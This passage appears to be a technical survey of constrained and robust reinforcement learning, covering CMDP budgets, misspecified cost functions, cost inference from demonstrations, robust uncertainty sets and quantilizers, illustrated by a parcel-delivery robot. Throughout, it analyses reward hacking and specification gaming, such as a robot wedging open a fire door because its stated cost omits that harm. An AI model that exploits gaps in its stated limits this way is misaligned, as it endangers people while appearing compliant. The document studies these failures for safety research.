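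Reducing the step size δ shrinks the slack slowly, because the slack depends on the square root of δ. With the cost-advantage term held at 0.1, reducing the slack from 140 to 1 takes a step size almost 20,000 times smaller. In practice that term also shrinks when the new policy is closer to the old one, so the step size doesn't have to shrink as much. Achiam and colleagues also describe an update that includes the worst-case error in the constraint. If the first policy is within budget, this update keeps every later policy within budget, but its steps would be too small to be useful.

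CPO stayed close to its limits in the paper's simulations, so the bound is probably very pessimistic. But the theorem doesn't cover the algorithm used in those simulations, which relies on linear approximations and estimates from samples.

The slack at least doesn't accumulate, because each update's forecast cost is measured against the original budget d. Ma, Ji and Gao (2024), in *Adversarial Constrained Policy Optimization*, let the budget change during training to help the agent escape overcautious policies. They alternate between two stages, one that raises the reward under the current budget and one that lowers the cost without giving up that reward. Their worst-case bound on the increase in the budget is proportional to the number of updates in the two stages.

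Discounting also makes the budget a weaker limit on total harm over an episode. One of the simulated robots in the CPO experiments ran for 1,000 steps, and with a discount factor γ of 0.995, a cost at the last step counts only about 0.7% as much as the same cost at the first. An agent could satisfy a discounted budget by postponing harm. Harm counts equally throughout the episode only if γ is 1, which makes the CPO bound infinite.

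### A limit that moves with the policy

The trust region forbids large departures from the policy produced by the previous update. This resembles mild optimization, but the reference point moves with every update.

Suppose the robot starts by using all ten spots equally often, as the human couriers do, and its stated cost covers only the lift. Each update may change the policy by a KL divergence of at most 0.01 nats per parcel. If each update saves as many seconds as this limit allows, the robot leaves 99% of its parcels at the fire door after about 22 updates. It then blocks the door completely on 90% of mornings, compared with one in ten billion for the couriers.

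The KL divergences of the 22 updates add up to at most 0.22 nats per parcel, but the final policy diverges from the couriers' by about 2.2 nats per parcel. KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the distance for small changes, so the divergence after many short steps in one direction is much larger than the sum of the steps' divergences. More updates can take the robot arbitrarily close to pure maximization.

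A fixed anchor limits how far the robot can ever move from the couriers' behavior, whereas the trust region limits only how much the robot changes in each update. If the robot had to stay within the same 0.01 nats of the couriers at every parcel, its probability of leaving a parcel at the fire door could not exceed about 15%, however long it trained.

A trust region is there to keep the forecasts accurate, so its starting point need not be sensible either. *SHAPO* (Mani, Pequignot and colleagues, 2026) describes algorithms of this kind as starting from a random policy and improving it step by step. Staying close to that policy wouldn't make a robot safe, and no such algorithm is meant to stay there.

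### The cost that reaches the algorithm

Every guarantee above concerns the cost signal that the algorithm receives. Müller and colleagues allow this signal to be noisy as long as its average is correct, because the errors increasingly cancel out as the agent collects more rounds. If the robot's sensor sometimes reads a minute too high and equally often a minute too low, the robot will still learn how long it blocks the lift.

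More rounds don't help when the cost signal omits something, as the lift cost omits the fire door. They only make the robot more certain that blocking the exit adds no cost. In the Lagrangian method, the multiplier then falls to zero and the robot maximizes seconds saved. In CPO, the forecast stays well below the budget, so the cost constraint has no effect. With either method, better convergence makes the robot settle more reliably on a policy that blocks the exit.

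## What can be proved when the cost function is wrong

If the cost function is wrong but the owner can bound its error at every step, a budget still gives a guarantee, though a weaker one. If the cost function omits a harm, the budget gives no guarantee about that harm and can even make it worse.

### A known error at every step

Write c for the stated cost and c* for the true cost. Suppose that the stated cost never understates the true one by more than ε, so that c*(s, a) ≤ c(s, a) + ε for every state and action. Adding this up over the T steps of an episode gives, for any policy within its budget,

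E[c*₁ + … + c*_T] ≤ E[c₁ + … + c_T] + εT ≤ d + εT.

Only understatement matters here. Where the stated cost is too high, the robot loses some reward but does no extra harm.

The bound is tight. If the true cost exceeds the stated one by ε at every step, and the policy uses its whole budget, as the best policy usually does, then the true cost is d + εT. With d = 5, ε = 0.01 and T = 1,000, the true cost is 15, three times the budget, although no entry in the cost function is wrong by more than 0.01.

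The owner can compensate by lowering the budget to d − εT. In this example the new budget would be −5, which no policy can meet if costs are never negative. The correction is possible only when ε is at most d/T, here 0.005, so longer episodes need a more accurate cost function. Still, the error grows linearly in T, far more slowly than the (1/q)^T factor in step-by-step quantilization.

The bound assumes the worst error at every step. The actual gap between true and stated cost is

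Σ x(s, a) · (c*(s, a) − c(s, a)),

where x is the occupancy measure of the policy that the robot ends up with. Shmueli and Shperberg (2026), in *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination*, prove a related result for agents that train inside a world model, which is a learned simulator of their environment. The gap between predicted and real cost is the sum of two biases, one in the predicted cost of a step and one in the prediction of the cost still to come. Both are averages over the states that the real system visits. A safety margin based on these biases would need error bounds that training data can't usefully estimate, so they adjust the Lagrange multiplier by the cost measured in real episodes. If the model predicts half of every cost, for example, this method is unaffected. But it can't correct for a harm that the real measurements also leave out.

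Estimating the error is hard because the owner can only check the cost function against behaviour that has already happened. Suppose a blocked fire exit has a true cost of 1,000 and a stated cost of zero. The human couriers block the exit once in ten billion rounds, so the average error on their rounds is one ten-millionth of a unit. If a robot blocks the exit on every round, the average error on its rounds is 1,000. A cost function can therefore pass any realistic test on the couriers' records and fail completely once the robot optimizes.

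In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) report the same problem with rewards. They study reward hacking, in which an agent scores well on its stated reward and badly on the true one. In many realistic cases, the two rewards differ by arbitrarily large amounts in certain states, so a bound on their difference that holds in every state is no use.

### A cost that nobody wrote down

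We can give the robot in the lift example a third option. It can wedge open the fire door and carry the parcels up the stairs behind it. This saves almost as much time as holding the lift, and the stated cost is zero because the owner only thought of the lift. But an open fire door lets smoke into the stairwell during a fire, so the true cost is some large number M. This gives a complete MDP with one state, one step and three actions:

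| Action | Seconds saved | Stated cost | True cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold the lift | 120 | 8 | 8 |
| Wedge the fire door | 100 | 0 | M |
| Call the lift for each trip | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With a budget of five minutes, the best policy holds the lift in five rounds out of eight and wedges the fire door in the other three. It saves 112.5 seconds on average, and its stated cost is exactly five minutes. Its true cost is 5 + 3M/8, which has no upper bound because nothing in the problem limits M.

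In this example, the budget also causes the harm. The next table sets M to 1,000 and varies the budget:

| Budget | Holds the lift | Wedges the fire door | Stated cost | True cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 or more | Always | Never | 8 | 8 |
| 5 | 5 rounds in 8 | 3 rounds in 8 | 5 | 380 |
| 0 | Never | Always | 0 | 1,000 |

Without a budget, the robot would hold the lift every morning and leave the fire door alone. Each minute the owner cuts from the budget leads the robot to replace a mild harm that the cost function includes with a serious one that it omits, so tightening the limit out of caution makes the building more dangerous.

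The owner would get no warning from the Lagrange multiplier either. An extra minute of budget saves 15 seconds when the robot has only two options, but only 2.5 seconds when the fire door is also available, because the robot loses little time by switching to it. The owner would see a robot that meets its limit and would gain little from a looser one.

### Why maximizers find the errors

The robot ranks its options by reward and stated cost, so an option with an understated cost looks better than it is. This makes the robot more likely to choose that option, even if it isn't looking for hidden costs.

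Random errors have the same effect. Suppose the robot must choose a single route, and each of twenty fast routes would block the lift for six minutes, one more than the budget allows. A slow route stays well within the budget. The robot's cost estimates are right on average, with independent, normally distributed errors that have a standard deviation of one minute. Each fast route then has a 16% chance of appearing to be within budget. There is a 97% chance that at least one does, in which case the robot will take a route that exceeds the budget. With only five fast routes, the chance would be 58%. The estimates are right on average across all the routes, but they tend to be too low for the routes the robot chooses, and searching more routes makes this worse.

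*Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang et al., 2026) describes the effect for agents that plan with learned simulators. In the paper's hypothetical example, a robot loses track of an obstacle it can't currently see. The robot's model may then predict a clear path, and the planner may choose it.

*Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (2026) identifies underestimated future costs as a key cause of constraint violations during training. The proposed remedy keeps a memory of unsafe states from earlier exploration and adds an extra cost for returning to such regions. This should help with hazards that have already incurred a cost, but the wedged fire door would never enter the memory because it has never registered as a cost.

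### Does a budget only move the difficulty?

Laidlaw and colleagues object that constrained reinforcement learning "simply shifts the difficulty" from designing a reward function to specifying constraints and weights. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) similarly argues that an agent can satisfy all its safety constraints and still hack its reward. The fire door example supports both points, because the limit on the lift was sensible but did not cover the door.

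The usual reply is that some requirements are easier to write as limits. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* suggests that most problems we want to solve are easiest to specify with several objectives, one to maximize and the others to restrict what the agent may do. The owner might settle on a five-minute limit after talking to the residents. To get the same result from a penalty, the owner would also need to know how many seconds of delivery time a minute of blocked lift is worth.

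That exchange rate changes with the task. In the original lift example, the right rate is 15 seconds per minute. In a taller building, where holding the lift saves 240 seconds instead of 120, it would be 30, and a robot that still used 15 would hold the lift every morning. The five-minute budget works in both buildings. Lindner, Chen and colleagues (2023) prove in *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* that when two experts pursue different rewards under the same constraints, there may be no single penalty that makes both of them optimal, even with perfect knowledge of both tasks.

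So a budget does save the owner work, because they don't have to decide how much each harm should count against the reward. But this only helps with harms already on the owner's list, and the objection still applies to the others.

### Inferring costs from demonstrations

If the owner can't list every harm, the behaviour of careful people might reveal some of them. Inverse constrained reinforcement learning starts from demonstrations and usually a known reward, and looks for a cost function that would make the demonstrators' behaviour optimal. The evidence comes from actions that would have earned more reward but that the demonstrators avoided. For example, if couriers on a speed bonus never wedge open the fire door, even though it would save them time, we can infer that some rule forbids it.

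Yue, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, work out which cost functions are consistent with an expert's behaviour. An action that the expert avoids must lead to extra cost if it would have earned more reward than the expert's own choices, and to no extra cost otherwise.

This second condition leaves a gap. Suppose the couriers never cross the flat roof because it is a slow route, and crossing it would also damage the roof. The inferred cost of crossing is then zero, so the learned cost function won't stop the robot from crossing if it later has to deliver to a flat for which the roof is the fastest route.

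Yue and colleagues also compare cost inference with a simpler method that adds a correction to the reward. Their bound on the number of samples needed is larger for cost inference by a factor of 1/(1 − γ)², which is 10,000 when the discount factor γ is 0.99. But the learned costs preserve safety wherever the critical regions of the old and new environments overlap, whereas a reward correction can fail there if a larger reward in the new environment outweighs it.

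According to *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), different combinations of rewards and constraints can explain the same behaviour, so algorithms generally assume that the reward is known and look for the smallest set of constraints that fits the demonstrations. The couriers in the parcel example would mislead such an algorithm because they use the slowest spot as often as the fastest. If the algorithm assumed that they maximize speed, it would infer a rule that doesn't exist.

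Inferring the reward as well as the cost is harder still. Without constraints, and under suitable assumptions about how the expert randomizes, behaviour determines the reward up to potential shaping, an adjustment that does not change which policy is best. *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) shows that this no longer holds when a constraint is active, meaning that the expert is right at the limit. A courier who dislikes blocking the lift can then behave exactly like one who is obeying a rule. An owner could plan against every cost function that fits the data instead of choosing one, but this requires the true cost function to be among them.

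Even with a known reward, the inferred constraint may not be the one the expert had in mind. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (Qadri, Swamy and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of someone driving through a forest. The driver's rule is not to hit trees, but the algorithm learns to avoid every combination of position and speed from which hitting a tree is inevitable. An expert who never crashes never enters those states either, so the two rules produce identical demonstrations.

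The larger set depends on the vehicle. In simulations of a strongly and a weakly steerable car, the forbidden region was larger for the weakly steerable one. If the owner transfers that region to a more agile car, the car will be needlessly cautious, but this is safer than the reverse mistake.

However, the theorem assumes that the expert sometimes visits every safe state, so any state the expert never visits must be unsafe. In the proof, the inferred cost of a state is the logarithm of a density ratio, which is how often an unconstrained learner visits the state divided by how often the expert does. The learned cost therefore measures how far the learner departs from the expert.

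Newer work reduces the risk of collecting the data. Earlier methods often had to explore, or needed recordings of behaviour that might break the rules. *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (Zhang, Chou and Chiu, 2026) presents a method that uses only safe demonstrations. It learns how the system responds near the demonstrated behaviour, simulates nearby alternatives that would have earned more reward, and treats these as examples of forbidden behaviour. The method relies on experts who are at least locally optimal, and it gives little information about hazards far from anything the experts did.

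*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026) presents a method for learning both the cost function and the budget from preferences, much as developers train cost models for language models. But people can only express a preference against a harm they notice.

### Certifying policies without knowing the cost

Lindner and colleagues avoid choosing one cost function. They describe each demonstrator by its feature expectations, the average per-episode totals of certain measured quantities. They assume every true cost is a weighted sum of these quantities, but the weights and the limits can be unknown. The demonstrators may have different, unknown rewards and don't need to be good at their tasks, as long as they stay within the true limits.

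Suppose the two features are minutes of blocked lift and minutes of wedged-open fire door. Courier A averages (4, 0) and courier B averages (0, 2). A robot that averages (2, 1) is halfway between them, so its true cost is the average of theirs. If both couriers stay within a limit on true cost, the robot does too.

The same argument covers the convex hull of the demonstrations, meaning all of their weighted averages. If the robot's feature expectations f(π) equal Σ wᵢ f(πᵢ), with non-negative weights wᵢ that add up to one, and φ is the unknown list of cost weights, then

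φ · f(π) = Σ wᵢ (φ · f(πᵢ)) ≤ Σ wᵢ d = d.

A robot that averages (3, 1) is outside the hull. It may be harmless, but the true rule could be that a quarter of the lift minutes plus half of the fire door minutes must not exceed one. All three couriers obey this rule, and the robot breaks it with a total of 1.25. Lindner and colleagues prove that for every policy outside the hull, there is a rule that all the demonstrations obey and the policy breaks. The hull is therefore the largest set of policies that can be certified as safe from the demonstrations alone. Its flat sides are linear limits on the features, so the robot can find the best certified policy by solving an ordinary CMDP.

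The hull would stop the robot from wedging the fire door open every morning if it left the door open for more than two minutes. This doesn't require knowing how harmful the open door is, but the fire door has to be among the features.

In a finite problem, the owner can avoid this by using the whole occupancy measure as the features, since every cost on states and actions is a weighted sum of its entries. But a certified policy must then take each action in each state exactly as often as some mixture of the couriers does, so it can't save more time on average than the best single courier.

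Coarser features leave more room for improvement, but also for harm. Suppose the features count the parcels left at each of the ten spots, and the couriers average one parcel per spot. A robot that picks one spot at random each morning and leaves all ten parcels there has the same averages, so the hull certifies it. The robot would choose this policy if making one stop is faster than making ten. But it blocks the fire exit on one morning in ten, while the couriers almost never do. The harm occurs because ten parcels are in the same place at once, which no weighted sum of these averages can measure.

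The guarantee also requires a lot of data, because the owner has to estimate the feature expectations from recorded episodes. With ten features, twenty demonstrators, one limit and a discount factor of 0.99, the bound requires about 3,000 episodes from each demonstrator. The owner can then be 95% confident that a policy in the estimated hull exceeds the limit by at most one unit, where the highest possible cost is 100.

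Lindner and colleagues tested the method in a driving simulator. It learned from demonstrations of cars turning left and right at a junction, then had to drive straight across. Every policy it found inside the hull was safe. The method needed about 200 demonstrations to drive well. When its search found no policy inside the hull, the car stopped before the junction.

### Costs that appear after the act

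The robot could also learn the cost function from the costs it receives after each episode. Brantley, Dudík and colleagues propose an algorithm in *Constrained episodic reinforcement learning in concave-convex and knapsack settings* for problems with finitely many states and actions. The agent learns what every action would have cost under full feedback, but only the costs of the actions it took under bandit feedback.

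*Truly Adapting to Adversarial Constraints in Constrained MABs* (2026) summarizes the usual guarantees. If costs come from a fixed but unknown distribution, both the lost reward and the total violation grow roughly as the square root of the number of episodes, as in Müller and colleagues' result. If costs are adversarial, meaning they can change in any way between episodes, the average violation per episode still shrinks to zero, but the agent is only guaranteed a fraction of the best possible reward. *Beyond Slater's Condition in Online CMDPs with Stochastic and Adversarial Constraints* (2025) studies both cases without assuming that some policy is strictly under budget.

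Protection against adversarial costs doesn't cover every mistake in the cost function, because the adversary has to reveal the costs after each episode. If the residents complain about the wedged fire door on Monday, the robot can take this into account on Tuesday. But if the harm appears only when there is a fire, and fires happen on one morning in 10,000, the robot will wait 10,000 mornings on average for its first evidence, which would be the event the owner wanted to prevent.

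If the feedback never includes the harm, no algorithm can learn to avoid it from that feedback. Suppose three versions of the building have the same time savings and the same reported lift minutes, but a different option has a hidden cost of M in each: holding the lift, wedging the fire door, or calling the lift. The robot's data look the same in all three versions, so its probability of choosing a given option is also the same in all three. It must choose at least one option with probability 1/3 or more. In the version where that option is harmful, the expected hidden cost is at least M/3 per round, however large M is.

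The positive results all rely on information that the owner lacks when a harm is never observed. This information is either an error bound that limits M, a feature model that lets the owner detect the harm from quantities they already measure, or cost feedback after the harm has happened.

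## What can be proved for a whole set of possible cost functions

An owner who doesn't know the true cost function may still be able to describe a range of possibilities. The uncertainty set, written 𝒞, is the collection of cost functions that the owner thinks could be true. A robust CMDP asks for the best policy that meets the budget under every one of them:

maximize R(π) subject to C_c(π) ≤ d for every cost function c in 𝒞.

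Here C_c(π) is the policy's expected total cost when c is the cost function. If the true cost function is in the set, the policy keeps expected harm within d, even if nobody knows which member it is. This problem is not much harder than an ordinary CMDP when the robot knows how its actions change the world, but it becomes much harder when the transitions are uncertain as well.

### Why known transitions keep the problem convex

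For a single cost function c, the expected cost is Σ x(s, a) · c(s, a), which is linear in the occupancy measure x. The robust constraint limits the worst case,

W(x) = max over c in 𝒞 of Σ x(s, a) · c(s, a).

The worst-case cost W is a convex function of the occupancy measure. If a policy's occupancy measure is halfway between x and y, its cost under any function in the set is the average of what x and y cost under that function, and these are at most W(x) and W(y). Its worst-case cost is therefore at most the average of W(x) and W(y), and the same argument works for any other weighting. The occupancy measures within budget then form a convex set, so a search over them can't get stuck at a policy that is only locally best.

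The same calculation extends the guarantee to every weighted average of the cost functions in the owner's set, and to every cost function that is nowhere higher than one of these averages.

Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs*, study cost-robust MDPs, in which the agent simply minimizes its worst-case cost and the transitions are known. They show that this is equivalent to minimizing a convex function of the occupancy measure, because any such function is the worst case over some set of costs. Divergence from a base policy is one such function, which makes the result relevant to KL budgets. They also prove that gradient descent on the policy itself works if every state has some chance of being the first, even though cost is not a convex function of the policy's probabilities. Their bound on the number of updates grows as 1/ε⁴, where ε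 is the error, so halving the error could take 16 times as many updates.

### Lists, intervals and a limit on total error

The simplest uncertainty set is a finite list of cost functions. The linear program for an ordinary CMDP has one budget constraint, and with a list of twenty cost functions it has twenty. These constraints are no stricter than necessary, because they rule out a policy only if it exceeds the budget under a cost function that the owner considers possible.

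However, the owner has to list complete cost functions rather than separate harms. In the example with three options, holding the lift saves 120 seconds and costs eight, and wedging the fire door saves 100 seconds and might cost 1,000. If the owner lists one cost function for the lift and another for the fire door, each with a budget of five, the robot may hold the lift in five rounds out of eight and wedge the door in one round out of 200. If both harms are real, the true cost is the sum of the two functions, which comes to ten. The guarantee covers averages of the listed functions but not their sum. If the owner adds the sum to the list, the robot stops wedging the door.

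A list of cost functions can also make the budget impossible to meet. Suppose the robot must take either the lift or the stairs. One cost function assigns a cost of eight to the lift and zero to the stairs, and the other does the reverse. Taking each half the time costs four on average under both functions, and every other mixture costs more under one of them. With a budget of three, no policy is feasible, although either function alone would allow a policy with zero cost. In general, no policy is feasible exactly when some weighted average of the listed functions puts every policy over budget. In this example, the equally weighted average assigns a cost of four to both options, so every policy exceeds the budget of three.

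The second kind of set gives each entry in the cost table an interval, from the stated cost c(s, a) to an upper end c(s, a) + e(s, a). The robot can't take an action a negative number of times, so the worst case has every entry at its upper end. The owner can therefore put the upper ends into the table and solve an ordinary CMDP. This is the most cautious of the three sets because it assumes that all the errors occur at once and at full size. If even the least harmful policy exceeds the budget at the upper ends, no policy is feasible.

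*Trading Safety Versus Performance* (Chow, Pavone and colleagues, 2015) uses a compromise from robust optimization called the budgeted interval set. Each entry may still rise by up to e(s, a), but the rises together may not exceed a total Γ. If Γ is zero, the stated costs are exact. If Γ equals the sum of all the e(s, a), the set includes the case where every cost is at its upper end.

To find the worst case for a given policy, one spends Γ on the most frequently visited entries first. The extra cost is then the lowest value, over all thresholds μ ≥ 0, of

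μΓ + Σ e(s, a) · [x(s, a) − μ]₊,

where [ ]₊ replaces negative numbers by zero. Listing every corner of the set could require exponentially many budget rows. Chow and colleagues instead derive this formula from linear programming duality and make μ a variable, so the linear program has only about twice as many variables as before.

To compare the sets, suppose holding the lift costs between 8 and 10, wedging the fire door costs between 0 and 20, and calling the lift for each trip costs nothing and saves nothing. The budget is 5.

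| Errors the robot allows for | Holds the lift | Wedges the door | Seconds saved | True cost if both are at the upper end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.5% of rounds | 37.5% | 112.5 | 13.75 |
| Total of 4 | 25% | 75% | 105 | 17.5 |
| Total of 10 | 28% | 28% | 61 | 8.3 |
| Full intervals | 50% | Never | 60 | 5 |

In every row, the cost is at most five for every cost function in that row's set, as guaranteed. But a little robustness makes the robot wedge the door twice as often. With a total error of four, it has to assume that wedging could cost four units. That is half the known cost of holding the lift, so the robot shifts from holding the lift to wedging the door. If the true costs are at the upper ends of their ranges, this robot does more harm than one that treats the stated costs as exact.

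Chow and colleagues measured how caution affects a robot's probability of success in a simulated building. The robot had to reach a target before a deadline, and the faster it moved along a corridor, the more likely it was to break down. The constraint cost was travel time, and any corridor could take up to 50% longer than stated. With a deadline of 237 time units, the probability of success was 98.5% when the robot planned with the stated times. It fell to 88.5% when Γ was 0.5% of its maximum, to 74.6% at 2.5%, and to 73.2% at 25%, after which it stayed the same. The fall is probably steep because a route uses few of the entries in the table, so even a small Γ is enough to raise nearly all the entries on the route.

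The most cautious robot also left much of its budget unused. In simulations with the stated travel times, it used about 159 of its 237 units on average, because it had allowed for every corridor taking 50% longer. Average time also understates how late some robots arrive, because a robot that breaks down stops using time and so lowers the average. With a deadline of 175, episodes took 115 units on average, but successful episodes averaged 200.

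### Uncertain transitions

Most papers on robust CMDPs assume that the cost function is known and the transitions are uncertain. The owner knows what a minute of blocked lift costs, for example, but not how often the doors will jam. The uncertainty set 𝒫 then contains transition models, and the budget has to hold under each of them. *Robust Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Miao and Zou, 2022) gives the example of a drone that crashes because its battery drains faster in reality than in its training simulator. Robustness to uncertain transitions doesn't help against hidden costs.

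These problems usually assume rectangularity, which means that each state-action pair has its own set of possible transitions and the worst case can be any combination of choices from these sets. Dynamic programming can then find the worst case one step at a time. Without some structure of this kind, even computing the worst-case cost of one fixed policy is NP-hard.

Rectangularity can make the robot too cautious. If the lift is slow on every floor in cold weather and normal on every floor otherwise, there are two possible models. A rectangular set also includes every mix of slow and normal floors, and the robot has to plan for whichever is worst. Weaker versions of rectangularity tie some transitions together, for example by letting the worst case vary freely between states but not between the actions in one state.

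In *Robust Constrained-MDPs* (Russel, Benosman and Van Baar, 2020), the set for each state and action contains every distribution over next states within a certain distance of the estimated one. That distance is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of observations. For a problem with ten states, ten actions and 100 observations of each pair, allowing a 5% chance of error gives a set in which up to about 27% of the probability can move to other outcomes. The method trains the policy with a Lagrange multiplier on episodes simulated under a worst-case model. Its one experiment, on ordering stock for a shop, compares returns but gives no figures for the constraint cost. Mankowitz and colleagues proposed a similar method for continuous control in the same year.

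Wang and colleagues call both methods heuristic because the worst-case model changes with the policy and the updates ignore this. This objection is partly too strong, because Kitamura and colleagues' 2026 analysis shows that the gradient under the current worst-case model gives a valid direction for reward or cost alone. The more serious problem is that Russel and colleagues simulate each episode under one model, the worst for either the reward or the cost, and the other quantity may have a different worst case.

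Wang and colleagues take the worst case of each quantity separately and prove that their algorithm converges to a policy that meets the constraint in every model. But they prove only that this policy is a stationary point, meaning that no small change improves its score to first order, so much better policies may exist.

### Why strong duality can fail

When transitions are known, reward minus λ times cost is itself a reward function in a single MDP. When transitions are uncertain, the worst model for the reward may differ from the worst model for the cost, so their weighted sum may not describe the robot's performance in any one model. Wang and colleagues also show that the set of occupancy measures under worst-case transitions may not be convex, and the usual proof of strong duality relies on that convexity.

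*Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives a counterexample with two states. One can picture it as a robot that earns one unit of reward for every step at work and nothing at its charger. At work it can stay or try to reach the charger, and after each visit it returns to work. An attempt succeeds with a fixed but unknown probability between 25% and 75%. Each step counts half as much as the one before, and the robot's discounted charging time must meet a required minimum. A 25% success rate is the worst case for charging, but 75% is the worst case for work because the robot is then away more often.

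The paper illustrates the gap with a minimum of 1, which no policy can reach because the robot can guarantee at most 2/9. But the paper's formulas do show a gap for a minimum of 1/9. The best memoryless policy attempts to charge 8/17 of the time and guarantees a reward of 1.7. The Lagrangian bound is 19/11, or about 1.727, so strong duality fails slightly.

The gap comes from the restriction to memoryless policies. Suppose the robot tosses a coin at the start of each episode and either always tries to charge or never does. Its guaranteed charging time is 1/9, half of 2/9, which meets the requirement. Its guaranteed reward is 19/11, the average of 16/11 and 2. If the success rate were known, some memoryless policy would match the coin toss in both reward and charging time. But that policy is different for each success rate, so no single one can replace the coin toss when the rate is unknown.

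### Methods that avoid the multiplier

*Near-Optimal Policy Identification in Robust Constrained Markov Decision Processes via Epigraph Form* (Kitamura, Kozuno and colleagues, 2024) proves that Lagrangian training can fail even if strong duality holds. The proof uses two transition models, where a policy change that improves the objective under one model worsens the constraint under the other. At a particular multiplier the two gradients can cancel, so training stops at a policy that is clearly worse than another.

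Their alternative is the epigraph form, which replaces the weighted sum with a target. In the original lift example, with a budget of five minutes, the robot checks whether any policy can save 60 seconds and stay within budget. If one can, it tries a higher target, and if not, a lower one. Halving the remaining range each time quickly finds the best achievable saving, 75 seconds.

For each target y, the robot looks for a policy that minimizes the larger of two shortfalls,

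max( y − worst-case reward, worst-case cost − d ),

and the target is achievable if this can be zero or less. At each update the robot works only on the larger shortfall, so it never adds two conflicting gradients together.

The paper originally claimed that this was the first algorithm guaranteed to find a near-optimal policy for a robust CMDP, but a later erratum withdraws that result. The proof had replaced a set of gradients with its convex hull, which can change the answer. For instance, every number in the set {−1, 1} has size 1, but the hull also contains zero. The epigraph form is a standard equivalence and doesn't depend on this step. However, the search for the best policy at a given target can fail, because gradient descent can get stuck there too.

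Kitamura and colleagues' 2026 paper contains an example with three states and two transition models. One policy has a worst-case cost of 0.505 and another has 0.1, but every small change to the first makes it worse. If gradient descent starts at the first policy and takes small steps, it stays close to that policy forever.

The paper also proves that no algorithm can solve the general problem efficiently unless P = NP. Finding a near-optimal policy is NP-hard when there is a finite list of cost functions and the transitions are uncertain, even if the transition set is finite and rectangular. For a robust CMDP with rectangular transitions, even deciding whether a feasible policy exists is NP-hard. Uncertainty about only the costs or only the transitions can be handled efficiently, since a list of cost functions with known transitions gives a linear program, and dynamic programming can minimize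 one known cost under rectangular transitions.

These results describe the hardest cases, and the epigraph method may still work well on others. In the 2024 experiments on small, randomly generated problems with five constraints, it quickly found feasible policies with low costs, while the Lagrangian methods failed to find a feasible policy in some settings.

Ma and colleagues also avoid the multiplier, but without a separate search for each target. Their Rectified Robust Policy Optimization estimates the worst-case reward and costs of the current policy and then does one of three things:

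- If a constraint is violated by more than a tolerance, it updates the policy to reduce that violation.
- If the constraints hold but the reward has fallen below the best level so far, it updates the policy to raise the reward.
- If both are satisfactory, it saves the policy and sets the target to the policy's reward.

After K updates, the expected loss of reward is at most a term that shrinks as 1/√K plus a term proportional to the diameter of the transition set. The diameter is the most that the probability of an event can differ between two models in the set. The tolerance for constraint violations has the same two terms. More training reduces only the first term, so the guarantee is weakest for sets with a large diameter, where robustness matters most.

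The original version of the paper left out the diameter because of an error in the proof, which the authors corrected after a public review. They also acknowledge that ignoring the uncertainty and training on a single model should give a bound of the same form. The theory therefore gives little reason to prefer the robust method.

In one experiment, a robot trained on firm ground in a small grid world, where it could take a short path beside obstacles or a longer, safer one. The robust method learned the longer path, while an otherwise similar method without robustness learned the short one, which risks breaking the constraint when the ground is slippery.

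### Robustness to faulty observations

An agent may also have the right costs and transitions but misread its surroundings. A common defence adds a penalty to the training objective when small changes in the observations would change the agent's behaviour. Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026), in *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a penalty with a fixed weight is a Lagrangian method with a fixed multiplier. They instead set a minimum for performance under the worst observation errors and adjust the weight during training until the policy meets that minimum.

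As with a cost budget, the designer doesn't have to choose an exchange rate. The constraint itself is hard to measure, so the method relies on upper bounds on how much performance the errors can remove. One of these bounds is

2 · r_max · D / (1 − γ)²,

where r_max is the largest possible reward in absolute value and D is the average difference that the errors make to the probability of any set of actions. With a discount factor γ of 0.99, the bound is informative only if D is below 1%, because total reward can't fall by more than 200 times r_max anyway. An agent that passes this test is still robust only to errors of the assumed size.

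### Choosing the set

All of these guarantees hold only inside the uncertainty set. If every cost function in the set gives wedging the fire door a cost of zero, a robust robot treats wedging it as free, just as an ordinary robot would. Russel and colleagues can estimate a set of transitions from data because the robot sees what happens after each action, but the owner has no such data on the harm from an open fire door.

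Making the set very large doesn't solve the problem either. Suppose the owner allows for the possibility that any action at any step could cost anything from zero to B. Every policy then has a worst-case cost of BT, because each of the T steps could cost B. Either all policies meet the budget or none do, so the constraint no longer helps the robot choose between them.

With a limit Γ on the total error, policies differ in their worst-case cost, because the worst case puts the error on the actions that the robot takes most often. But the robot can reduce that cost only by varying its behaviour, which gives it no more reason to avoid the fire door than to avoid a doormat. The set of cost functions has to include some information about which behaviour is safer. A trusted base policy could supply this information if the owner defines the set as all cost functions under which that policy does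 little harm on average.

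## What can be proved when only a base policy is trusted

Suppose the owner can't describe the true cost function but trusts human couriers to do little harm, at most k units per round on average, including harms nobody has thought of. The owner can then define an uncertainty set without listing any harms. It contains every nonnegative cost function that averages at most k under the couriers' behaviour. A function in this set can assign an enormous cost to something the couriers rarely do. The best policy for the whole set still has a simple form, and for a single decision it is a quantilizer.

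### The bound for a single decision

Write π₀(a) for the probability that the base policy takes option a, and π(a) for the agent's probability. A q-quantilizer gives each of its top-ranked options probability π₀(a)/q, except that the last one gets only whatever is left. No option therefore becomes more than 1/q times likelier, and for any cost function c that is never negative,

Σ π(a) · c(a) ≤ Σ (π₀(a)/q) · c(a) = (1/q) · Σ π₀(a) · c(a).

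The left side is the quantilizer's expected cost, and the right side is 1/q times the base policy's. This completes the proof of Jessica Taylor's guarantee. Costs must be non-negative because the proof replaces each probability with a larger one, which would lower the total if the cost were negative.

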